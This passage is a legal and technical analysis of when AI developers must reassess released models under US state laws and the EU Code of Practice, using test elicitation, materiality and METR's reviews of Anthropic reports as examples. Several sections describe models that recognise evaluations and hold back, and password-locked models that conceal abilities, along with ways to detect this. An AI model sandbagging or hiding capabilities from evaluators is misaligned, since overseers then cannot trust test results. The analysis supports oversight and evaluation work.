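Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The act exempted changes that resulted from a system's continued learning if the organisation using it had planned them at its first impact assessment and documented them. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption. An organisation that used a high-risk system, for example to screen job applicants, had to complete a new impact assessment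 within 90 days after a substantially modified version became available. Colorado's act tied its definition directly to reassessment, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The Colorado definition would have left out changes that made a known risk worse. If a company had recorded in its first assessment that a hiring tool might favour men, an update that doubled that bias would arguably have increased an existing risk without creating a new one. The definition also depended on whether a new risk was foreseeable, so a company that looked less carefully might have concluded more easily that there was none.

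Colorado's definition never took effect, because the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May with a narrower law on automated decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked the state's attorney general to revisit proposed rules on AI in consequential decisions, partly because companies would have little time to comply.

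SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set numerical thresholds for when fine-tuning would create a new model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model, and taken on duties for it, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative of the original, whose developer would have had to guard against the risks of derivatives as well.

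The compute threshold is fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the compute used to train an original model with 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's one third, but only 6% for a model trained with 5 × 10^26. As computing became cheaper, a modifier could also have passed the compute threshold while spending less than $10 million. At the speed assumed in the earlier H100 example, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, so this could have happened if the modifier paid less than about 60 cents per chip-hour. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have partly addressed such problems by requiring a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year.

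Like the one-third test, these thresholds were easy to check in advance but would have missed the small modifications that cause emergent misalignment.

### What "material" means in securities law

US lawyers who see "material" in a disclosure law will probably think of the Supreme Court's definition in securities law. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what companies must disclose to shareholders before a vote, the court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The court rejected a lower standard that covered any fact a shareholder might consider important, partly because companies would then protect themselves by disclosing masses of trivial detail.

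*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to uncertain events. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied in public that it was holding merger talks. The company argued that such talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be for the company, so an unlikely merger can still be material.

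That reasoning applies well to catastrophic risk. If new tests raised the estimated yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an attack would still be very unlikely, but the increase could be material because the harm would be so large. The "total mix" idea is also useful for updates. If a developer has already published results for a stronger version of a model, readers might learn little new from a report on a slightly weaker one.

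The Supreme Court's preference for context over fixed limits also carries over to AI models. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), it held unanimously that reports of a drug's side effects can be material even if they are not statistically significant. A developer that relied on securities law to interpret "material" could not easily dismiss a worrying result just because it came from a small number of tests.

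Materiality in securities law depends on what matters to an investor deciding whether to buy, sell or vote, and that perspective is harder to apply to SB 53. SB 53 serves the public and the government, and its text does not identify a decision that its reports must inform. A regulator might consider a three-point rise on a virology test important, while an ordinary user would not. Federal securities cases also don't bind a California court interpreting a state AI law. Enforcement differs too, since investors can sue over misleading statements, but only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

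"Material" also has different functions within SB 53. It concerns causation where the law refers to a model that "materially contributes" to a death, while in "material modification" it describes a change. The Supreme Court's test was written for facts, and its closest match in SB 53 is the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which resembles the securities rules in wording and purpose. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

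That ban could act as a weak information trigger. Suppose the developer in the break-in example wrote in March that its model could not solve half the exercises. After the university's June result, repeating that claim without qualification could be misleading, and the developer would struggle to defend it as reasonable. It is less clear whether the developer must correct the original page. In securities law, federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was accurate when made. Even if the developer corrected the page, SB 53 would not require it to repeat the assessment.

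### Should developers set their own trigger?

It makes sense for developers to write the first definition, because they know which changes they make and which test results those changes affect. If a legislature had set a numerical threshold in 2025, it might already be a poor one. A large developer must also follow its own published framework, so the attorney general can enforce a specific promise in it, such as a promise to report every five-point gain.

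But this also gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises. A company that commits to a five-point threshold can be fined for missing a six-point gain, but a breach would be very hard to prove if it had left the matter to its safety team's judgement. The law penalises a failure to follow the framework but doesn't set a standard for how strict the framework's criteria must be. A developer may also redact parts of the published framework, for example to protect trade secrets, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can.

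Under the 30-day rule, a developer could loosen its criterion on Monday, release an update without a report on Tuesday, and publish the looser criterion four weeks later. The law does not settle whether a criterion that was unpublished at release can excuse the missing report. The attorney general could argue that it cannot, because the law requires developers to publish the framework they follow.

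Developers have less incentive to define the term narrowly than they would under the EU's Code, because a substantial modification creates little extra work for them. Most large developers already publish system cards for their main releases, and a short report on an update takes far less work than a full assessment. Letting developers define the term is therefore reasonable in a law that mainly requires disclosure. If the law required new safety tests after every substantial modification, a developer could avoid months of work by choosing a narrow definition, so letting it define the term would be a poor choice.

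New York could remove some of the weakness without losing the flexibility. DIGIT could require by rule that every criterion include a baseline and cover tools and safeguards as well as training. It could also require developers to keep a list of the updates they judged insubstantial, with the test results behind each decision. Officials could then see whether a company had released five small updates in a row, and whether it had measured anything before deciding each was too small to report.

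## The EU code's test for new information about an unchanged model

The university's June result in the break-in example would not require a new assessment under the US state laws. The EU's Code goes further because one of its tests depends on what the developer has reason to believe about a model, even if the model has not changed since its release.

### From a continuous duty to a list of steps

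The underlying legal duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Because the duty covers use, it continues after release, but the article lists no events after which a provider must repeat this work. That makes the duty hard to enforce at any particular time, since a provider that had done nothing for nine months could reply that its next round of assessment was still to come.

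The Code ties the duty to events. In the Future of Life Institute copy of the text, the process runs through five measures:

1. Before release, the developer writes a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks in its Model Report. It also lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).
2. After release, it monitors the model, partly to find out whether the report needs an update (Measure 3.5).
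3. If it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been "materially undermined", it must update the report (Measure 7.6).
4. The update must rest on a full assessment (Measure 1.2).
5. The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days of its confirmation, without redactions unless national security law requires them (Measure 7.7).

Each update must include a changelog that describes how and why the report has changed, so the AI Office should be able to see which ground the developer relied on. The public may not be able to, because signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports and updates, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the changelog or the conditions listed under Measure 7.2.

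### The five example grounds

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of reasonable grounds. The first depends on what the developer wrote, two require a change in the model or its use, and two require only new knowledge.

| Example ground | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come true | A change or new knowledge, depending on the wording |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed, or will change, materially | A change to the model, its tools or its computing power |
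| The model's use, or its integration into products, has changed or will change materially | A change in use, which customers can cause on their own |
| Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one | New knowledge |
| Developments undermine the validity of past tests, improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was inaccurate, in each case materially | New knowledge |

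The university's June result falls under the last ground because it suggests that the March assessment was inaccurate. The model's capabilities have not changed, and five-attempt scoring is not a new method.

An event involving a competitor's model can also be a ground for reassessment, because the code defines a "similar model" as any general-purpose model that the developer assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.

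Measure 1.3 sets a separate test for the signatory's framework. The signatory must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The examples include a material change in how the signatory develops models, if that could foreseeably make a model's risks unacceptable. They also include safeguards becoming materially less effective, which the examples in Measure 7.6 do not mention. If someone published a reliable way around a model's filters, the signatory would therefore have a listed reason to assess its framework. It would have to use the general test, or the end of the fifth ground, to decide whether to update the Model Report.

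The June result could trigger both tests. If the framework required five attempts at each exercise and staff allowed only one, the company has failed to follow its framework. If the framework allowed single-attempt tests, it may be inadequate, and the company should check whether its other models have the same problem.

### How narrow conditions weaken the first ground

The first ground could be the most precise of the five, since the developer has told the AI Office in advance what would prove its justification wrong, but the developer also chooses the wording. Suppose the Model Report in the break-in example stated that the justification would fail if the model solved half the exercises in the company's own test, with one attempt at each. The university's result would not meet that condition, but it would meet one that covered any credible test allowing as many attempts as a real intruder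 could make. A developer could narrow the condition further by referring only to gains from additional training, and then new information about an unchanged model would never meet it.

The Code limits this tactic in two ways. First, the list must cover the reasonably foreseeable conditions, and better elicitation is easy to foresee. Measure 4.1 names "under-elicitation" as an uncertainty that developers must allow for in their safety margins, so a list that left it out would arguably be incomplete. Second, the other grounds still apply, since all five are only examples.

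Wording the conditions narrowly still helps the developer. If a broad condition had been met, the developer could hardly deny that it had to update the report. Without one, the AI Office has to argue that the June result materially undermines the justification, and the university can't easily help because it may never have seen the conditions.

The AI Office can object to weak conditions when it first receives the report, but the Code gives it no minimum standard to cite. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises the Code for leaving developers to decide what counts as relevant and as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgement calls, and that developers have to record their decision at each one. This would make it easier to compare companies' conditions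 and spot unusually narrow ones, but it would not make any company broaden them.

### Whose belief counts, and whether a developer must go looking

A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, even if it doesn't believe so itself. This is a more objective standard than actual belief. A developer that read the university's paper and was not persuaded would still have to update its report if a reasonable expert would have been. In practice the developer decides first, and the AI Office may learn of the decision much later or not at all.

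The time allowed for completing an update starts when the signatory "becomes aware of the grounds", but the Code does not specify whose awareness counts. If a safety researcher reads the paper in June and the head of risk hears about it in September, the start date depends on which of them counts. The closest guidance is in Commitment 8, under which signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that this work is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, concentrates on that assignment as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist. The sensible reading is that the company is aware once the information reaches anyone whose assigned job includes monitoring the risk. Otherwise a company could postpone the deadline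 by passing information upwards slowly.

Developers must also look for evidence. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring and gives examples such as user feedback, bug bounties, support for academic research, and watching public forums and collections of known malware. Signatories must consider these methods but don't have to use all of them. They must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. To keep track of serious incidents, they must also review sources such as media reports and research papers.

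A developer that missed a published paper about its own model would therefore have a poor excuse. But if it never became aware of the grounds, it could not have breached Measure 7.6. Its failure would be inadequate monitoring, and the AI Office would have to show that appropriate monitoring would have found the paper.

The AI Office seems to expect developers to study how people use their models as well as wait for reports. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it presented how analysing use after release can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such analysis is much harder for developers that have published their models' weights, because they cannot see what people do with their own copies.

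*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. It recommends set processes for all three. It also recommends that developers map each capability threshold to a specific response, which would leave them less room to argue about what to do once a finding shows that a model has crossed one. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

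### How much is "material"

The Code does not define "materially". A finding has to undermine the developer's justification, so its importance depends on both what the developer wrote and what the model can do. The score of 67 invalidates the justification of the developer whose limit is 50 exercises, but the competitor with a limit of 80 can still call the same score acceptable.

The competitor probably has to update its report too. The Code requires a safety margin, and in March the competitor's measured score of 20 was 60 points below its limit. In June the gap is 13 points. The competitor could reply that a safety margin exists to absorb surprises like this one, and that the score is still under the limit. But by the arithmetic used earlier, ten attempts at each exercise would raise the score to about 89 (1 − 0.8¹⁰ is 0.89), well over the limit. The true figure would probably be lower,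 but the competitor cannot know how much lower without running the test.

The code's text suggests that a finding can be material even if it would not make the risk unacceptable. The full assessment is meant to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so the developer can't require that answer before it starts. Measure 1.3 sets such a condition for incidents, which must be "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are not acceptable, but Measure 7.6 has no equivalent. Signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete.

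Under the Code's principle of proportionality, new information does not require a reassessment if it is too minor to justify the work. For example, a new result of 22 exercises instead of 20 would not justify weeks of work by specialists, unless the limit was 21.

A developer can make its justification harder to undermine by making cautious assumptions about the model's capabilities in its first assessment. Martino Lena describes some capability tests in which OpenAI counted refusals by its model GPT-6 Astra as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done what it declined to do. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks and refuses 25, and its developer reports a score of 45. If outsiders later get past the refusals and the model solves 15 of those 25, the total is 35, and the justification still holds. If the developer had reported 20, it would have to explain the higher score.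 The materiality test therefore gives developers a reason to be cautious at first, because they will face fewer reassessments later.

### How long is "a reasonable amount of time"?

When new information concerns an unchanged model, the developer "should" complete the update within a reasonable time, whereas deliberate changes have a fixed deadline. "Should" is weaker than the "will" used in most of the Code's commitments.

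Other deadlines in the Code give some idea of what response time is reasonable. For most risks and test methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation team to prepare, run and analyse its tests. Allowing for the rest of the assessment and internal approval, about two months seems reasonable for a finding that concerns a single risk. Six months looks like the outer limit, because that is how long a developer has to replace a safe reference model and how often it must normally update the report for its most capable models. A developer that took five months to respond to the June result would struggle to defend the delay, since the university's test needs only the same 100 exercises and some extra computing time.

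The five-day deadline for sending the update to the AI Office adds little pressure. An update is "confirmed" only when it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the five days don't start while a draft is waiting for a committee. (The extra 15 business days that signatories can sometimes claim are meant to help them place a model on the market, which makes them hard to justify for a model that is already there.)

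Publication of outside findings may be a more effective deadline. When independent evaluators find a problem using their access under Measure 3.5, the developer normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the finding. After about six weeks, customers and officials may know about the problem and can ask why the report has not changed.

The developer's handling of the model in the meantime matters more for safety than the date of the report. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, if it no longer considers the model's risks acceptable or can foresee that it soon won't. In the break-in example, the company could limit the model's use of network tools within days and finish the assessment later. But the duty to take these measures also depends on the developer's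 own judgement of the risk.

### How outsiders can force the issue

The university has no formal right to complain to the AI Office if the developer ignores its result. That right belongs to companies that build products on the model, which can use a European Commission complaints channel covering breaches of Article 55, including failures to assess and reduce systemic risks. The university could try to persuade one of the developer's customers to complain, or approach the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

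The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Suspicion is a lower standard than the reasonable belief in Measure 7.6, so the panel could act on evidence that would not yet oblige the developer to update its report. An alert must describe the facts, give reasons and have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)).

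Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers to look into the matter. In the Act's preamble, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*), which suggests a stronger effect, but the article's wording leaves the choice to the Commission. An alert would also put pressure on the developer directly, because signatories must take account of relevant information that the panel publishes or sends them. A developer that knew of an alert could hardly claim to have no grounds for reassessing its model.

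The AI Office can also act without an alert, since Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide that information on request, so the office could ask how the developer dealt with the June result. A note explaining why the result was immaterial would help the developer. If the developer had no record, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that anyone had considered whether the result mattered.

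The office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the access it can demand, which can include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer doesn't see what the evaluators are testing. In the break-in example, officials or their appointed experts could run the 100 exercises themselves with as many attempts as they liked.

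The European Commission's *Article 93*, which covers corrective measures, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not list Article 55. Articles 53 and 54 contain the duties that apply more widely to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. None of these powers clearly covers a request to repeat an assessment. The Commission would have to test the model itself, reach an understanding with the developer through informal talks, or begin proceedings that could end in a fine for breaching Article 55.

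In urgent cases, the July regulation allows interim measures before such proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that appears to show an infringement. The regulation also lets the Commission reopen a closed case, for example after "a significant change to the systemic risks" of the model. The June result does not fit that wording well, because the model was just as dangerous in March. It fits better under another listed reason, that the decision to close the case rested on incomplete information.

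### Exempted models

Under paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model exempted from the systemic-risk class must notify the Commission again after the kind of change described earlier, and also if "it becomes known" that the exemption was based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

Suppose a provider won its exemption by showing that its model scored far below the most advanced models on a set of benchmarks. A year later, outsiders show that, with a better prompt, the same model scores close to what those leading models scored at the time. The model has not changed, but the original figures were arguably incomplete, so the provider would have to notify the Commission. The Commission could then reverse its decision, and the duties in Article 55 would apply.

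The wording is stricter than Measure 7.6 in that it does not refer to the provider's own grounds for belief. It is also easier to apply, since the Commission's decision records the facts it relied on. But the provider has no Model Report and no duty under Article 55 to monitor the model, so it may learn that its figures were wrong only after others do.

### Developers that did not sign

Measure 7.6, which sets the test for new information, applies only to companies that have signed the code's safety chapter. In early 2026 xAI had signed that chapter but not the other two, and Meta still had not signed the code, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*.

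The AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers that do not adhere to the Code to show the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these developers compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences, so a developer with no procedure for responding to new evidence would have an obvious gap to explain. Developers outside the Code can also expect more requests for access to test their models.

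A developer that hasn't signed the code doesn't have to write a list of conditions in advance, keep a changelog or meet a five-day deadline. But it also can't rely on the word "materially", which does not appear in Article 55's duty to assess "possible systemic risks". If the developer in the break-in example had not signed, it would have to show the AI Office that its assessment was still adequate after the university had more than tripled the score. It could not argue instead that the June result fell short of an agreed threshold.

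Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, whether or not they have signed the Code. Many of these models have not changed in years, so new information is the most likely reason to reassess them. Until August 2027, the Act gives the AI Office little basis for insisting on such a reassessment.

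## Outside research and better testing methods as new evidence

If a developer has not changed its model, the reason to reassess it will usually come from outside the company. A university lab may get a higher score from the same model, or another group may show that the developer's tests could not have detected the danger they were designed to detect. How much either finding matters depends on what the original test result established. Such results often establish less than they seem to.

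### Why a test score is a lower bound

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a red-team score reflects more than the model itself. It also depends on how testers draw out the model's abilities, how they score its answers, what threat they have in mind and how they sample its responses. Testers can change any of these four and get a different score from the same weights.

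*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the size of these differences. It reviewed published results, without running new experiments, for five types of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. To compare the improvements, it estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

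These gains apply to particular benchmarks and don't simply multiply when testers combine several methods. The figures are also old. Before release, developers now train models to reason at length and use tools, so the same methods may add less today.

Later work supports this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) plots models' scores against the number of tokens allowed per task, going beyond the limits typical of published evaluations, and records where each curve flattens. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so their results are lower bounds too. They conclude that scores at a fixed token limit can understate a model's ability, since a model may fail only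 because it ran out of tokens.

Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 35 of 100 tasks. If the model answered the other 65 incorrectly, the score may be close to its limit. If it answered 40 incorrectly and ran out of tokens on 25, a larger token budget alone could raise the score to 60. Readers can't tell which case applies if the system card gives only the score of 35.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability scores as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. It also argues that developers of open-weight models should test what capabilities can be elicited from a model before releasing it, since they lose control of it afterwards.

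Outside research is stronger evidence when it finds a dangerous result than when it doesn't. An academic group that fails to get a dangerous result may have used an old model, a small budget or no tools, so its failure shouldn't reassure the developer much. A high score is harder to dismiss, unless the group made a scoring error or the model had already seen the answers. But a year of better methods should raise scores somewhat anyway, and a careful developer will have allowed for that.

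### Findings that undermine the test

Other findings do not change the score but give reasons to trust it less. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and may have stronger covert capabilities.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* offers a way to calculate how much weaker the evidence from failed attacks becomes when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a red-team attack gets dangerous instructions in 30% of attempts from a model that has the knowledge, and appears to do so in 1% of attempts from a model that lacks it. Ten failures in a row are then about 32 times as likely if the model lacks the knowledge (0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.7¹⁰). But if a model with the knowledge recognises half the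 attempts as tests and holds back, the attack's success rate falls to 15% and the ratio falls to about 4.6.

Testers get the 30% figure from a positive control, a reference model that they know has the capability. If the released model recognises tests and the control doesn't, the developer will overestimate how much a clean result proves. Because a model can recognise a test and still perform normally, testers can check whether recognition affects the results by making the same tasks look more like real work. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, independent evaluators should also get any chains of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. These sometimes include a remark that the task looks like a test.

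A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers have leaked into the training data, so a model can answer from memory. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If a developer argues that a newer model is safe because it scores no higher than a safe reference model, an inflated reference score can hide the newer model's added capability. Suppose both models scored 40 on a cyberattack benchmark, but the reference model scored only 32 after testers removed the leaked questions. If the newer model had never seen those questions, it would turn out to be 8 points more capable than the reference.

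Scoring can also go wrong. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of the limits of evaluation, cites work showing that using a different judge can change a model's benchmark score even when its responses stay the same.

Outside reviewers sometimes find errors in the published assessment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, that the sample was too small, and that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later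 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

So Anthropic's conclusion still held, but its published argument no longer supported it. Under the Code, a signatory in this position would have to correct its Model Report even though the risk was still acceptable.

### A result on the same model

A higher score on the released model itself is the most direct evidence, because it doesn't have to be extrapolated from another model. The score is more worrying if outside researchers got it using the public product with its safeguards on, since any customer could do the same.

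If the developer replies that the group made a mistake, it can easily check by repeating the experiment itself, because it has the weights and can ask for the tasks and code. It has little excuse for waiting until another lab does so.

A developer can also reply that no real attacker has the resources to use the method. That may be true, but a developer is in a good position to argue this only if it has already stated what resources it assumes attackers have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 75% for matching its elicitation to the efforts of likely attackers. The framework links elicitation to attackers' efforts in principle, but it doesn't specify what resources it assumes attackers have or how much compute testers should use for fine-tuning. Without such figures, a developer can dismiss any inconvenient method after the fact by saying it requires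 more resources than attackers have.

One credible result should be enough to make the developer rerun the test. A full reassessment of the risk is justified if the rerun confirms a gain larger than the combined error of the two measurements, and if the new score cuts into the safety margin.

### A result on a similar model

Outside groups often test whichever model is cheapest or easiest to get, so many findings concern a competitor's model. These findings can still be relevant to other developers. For example, emergent misalignment appeared in models of very different sizes after training on several kinds of bad advice, so a developer could hardly assume that its own model would not be affected.

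Capability gains transfer less reliably. Davidson and colleagues found that different enhancements help with different tasks, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that no single intervention accounts for the gains from extra compute. A scaffold that compensates for one model's poor memory may not help a model with good memory.

If the same method produces similar gains on two or three models from different developers, other developers should presume that it works on theirs and can add the gain to their own model's score. If a model scores 20 points below its developer's limit, a method that adds 5 points elsewhere can wait for the next scheduled test, but one that adds 18 should prompt a test now. Until someone has run that test, the finding doesn't justify redoing the whole assessment.

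### A laboratory model built to have a flaw

Researchers sometimes train a flaw into a model to find out whether tests would catch it. One common design is the password-locked model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a secret word. A developer can fairly object that the researchers put the flaw there, so the experiment provides no evidence that a commercial model has it.

But the experiment can still show that the developer's tests would have missed the flaw. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that if a model imitates a weaker one perfectly, no test of its behaviour can reveal the hidden ability unless testers alter the model. To do this, the study added random noise to the models' internal calculations. The noise raised the locked models' scores when the password was absent, apparently because it disrupted the concealment. It brought no appreciable gain when the password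 was supplied and the models were already performing at full strength. Fine-tuning can also expose a locked ability, and so can a lucky prompt if the imitation is imperfect.

The Code lists such purpose-built models, often called model organisms, among its examples of evaluation methods, so a signatory can't dismiss this research as irrelevant in principle. The signatory could run its own tests on a set of these models. The original assessment would look sound if the tests caught nine out of ten, but if they caught only one, a clean result on the released model would mean very little, and the signatory would have grounds to test it again with a method that can find the flaw.

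Evidence that the flaw can arise in ordinary training would make the case much stronger. Another lab would have to produce the flaw without trying to, using data and methods close to those developers use.

### A method that nobody has applied to the released model

The noise test is also an example of a new method that a developer could apply to a released model. Improved testing methods are among the Code's listed grounds for updating a Model Report. (US drug law similarly treats a new analysis of existing data as possible new safety information.)

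Researchers constantly publish new methods, and many will fail outside the paper that introduced them. A sensible first step, much smaller than a full reassessment, is to try the method on the released model. Any higher score would then come from the released model itself.

Before a developer has to run a new test on a released model, the method should have passed a positive control, meaning it detected the ability in a model known to have it. It should also not report the ability in models that lack it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a procedure with a high success rate provides no evidence if its rate is equally high on harmless models. Replication by a second group on another family of models would remove most of the remaining doubt. If a test is quick to run and the possible harm is severe, though, waiting for replication makes little sense, since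 running the test would take less time than debating whether it is needed.

### A score of 48% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer releases a model that solved 35 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and the developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves 50% of them. An outside group then gives the model a new scaffold that lets it check and correct its own work, and reports a score of 48%.

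The model is still below the threshold, but whether it is still acceptable depends first on the safety margin. With a margin of 5 points, the highest acceptable score is 45%, so the original result was acceptable and the new result of 48% is not. The same holds for any margin of more than 2 points, up to and including 15. With a margin of 2 points or less, the model remains acceptable. With a margin of more than 15 points, the developer should not have released it based on the first test.

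The developer could argue, with some justification, that it now needs a smaller margin because the margin was there to absorb better elicitation, which has now arrived. But if it had allowed 10 points for elicitation, it had predicted that nobody would get more than 45%, and that prediction was wrong. There will also be other scaffolds next year. The Code requires margins to account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and the developer now knows that one of its assessments was 13 points too low. If it allowed 13 points for the next model, that model could score no more than 37% in the first test.

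Measurement error makes the developer's position worse. If the tasks are a sample of all the attacks that matter, a score of 48% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. Larger tests would narrow the range, but slowly:

| Number of tasks | 95% range around a score of 48% | Approximate chance that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% to 58% | 34% |
| 400 | 43% to 53% | 21% |
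| 1,700 | 46% to 50% | 5% |

Most tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 1,700 tasks. With 100 tasks, the first score of 35% would mean a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that the true rate was above the 50% threshold. After the second score, the chance would be about 1 in 3. That is a material change in the ordinary sense of the word, even though both scores were below the threshold.

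Correcting for error can also help the developer. If the group tried ten scaffolds and published only the best score, part of the gain is probably luck. If all ten were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 3 points, the best score would overstate the true rate by about 4.6 points on average. The true rate would then be nearer 43%, which is acceptable with a 5-point margin. The group can check whether the gain is real by running the best-scoring scaffold on new tasks.

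The 13-point gain might also be due to chance. If the two groups used different sets of 100 tasks, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. If they used the same tasks, they can compare results task by task. Suppose the new scaffold solved 16 tasks that the old method had failed, and failed 3 that the old method had solved. A split this lopsided would appear by chance less than 1 time in 200. An outside group's finding is therefore much harder to dismiss if the group publishes its results for each task and the developer shares its own.

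On these numbers, a developer with a 5-point margin should immediately restrict the riskiest uses and rerun the scaffold. If the rerun gives more than 45%, the developer should redo its assessment of cyberattack risk. It wouldn't need to repeat unrelated work, such as its biology tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

METR had also criticised Anthropic in its spring review for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and by August the acceleration had become the main question.

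Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in how fast its models improve. To reach it, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company must "observe or expect" two years of normal progress in one year, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. SiliconANGLE reported that the August risk report concluded Anthropic had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before. The report's public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

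METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

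In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

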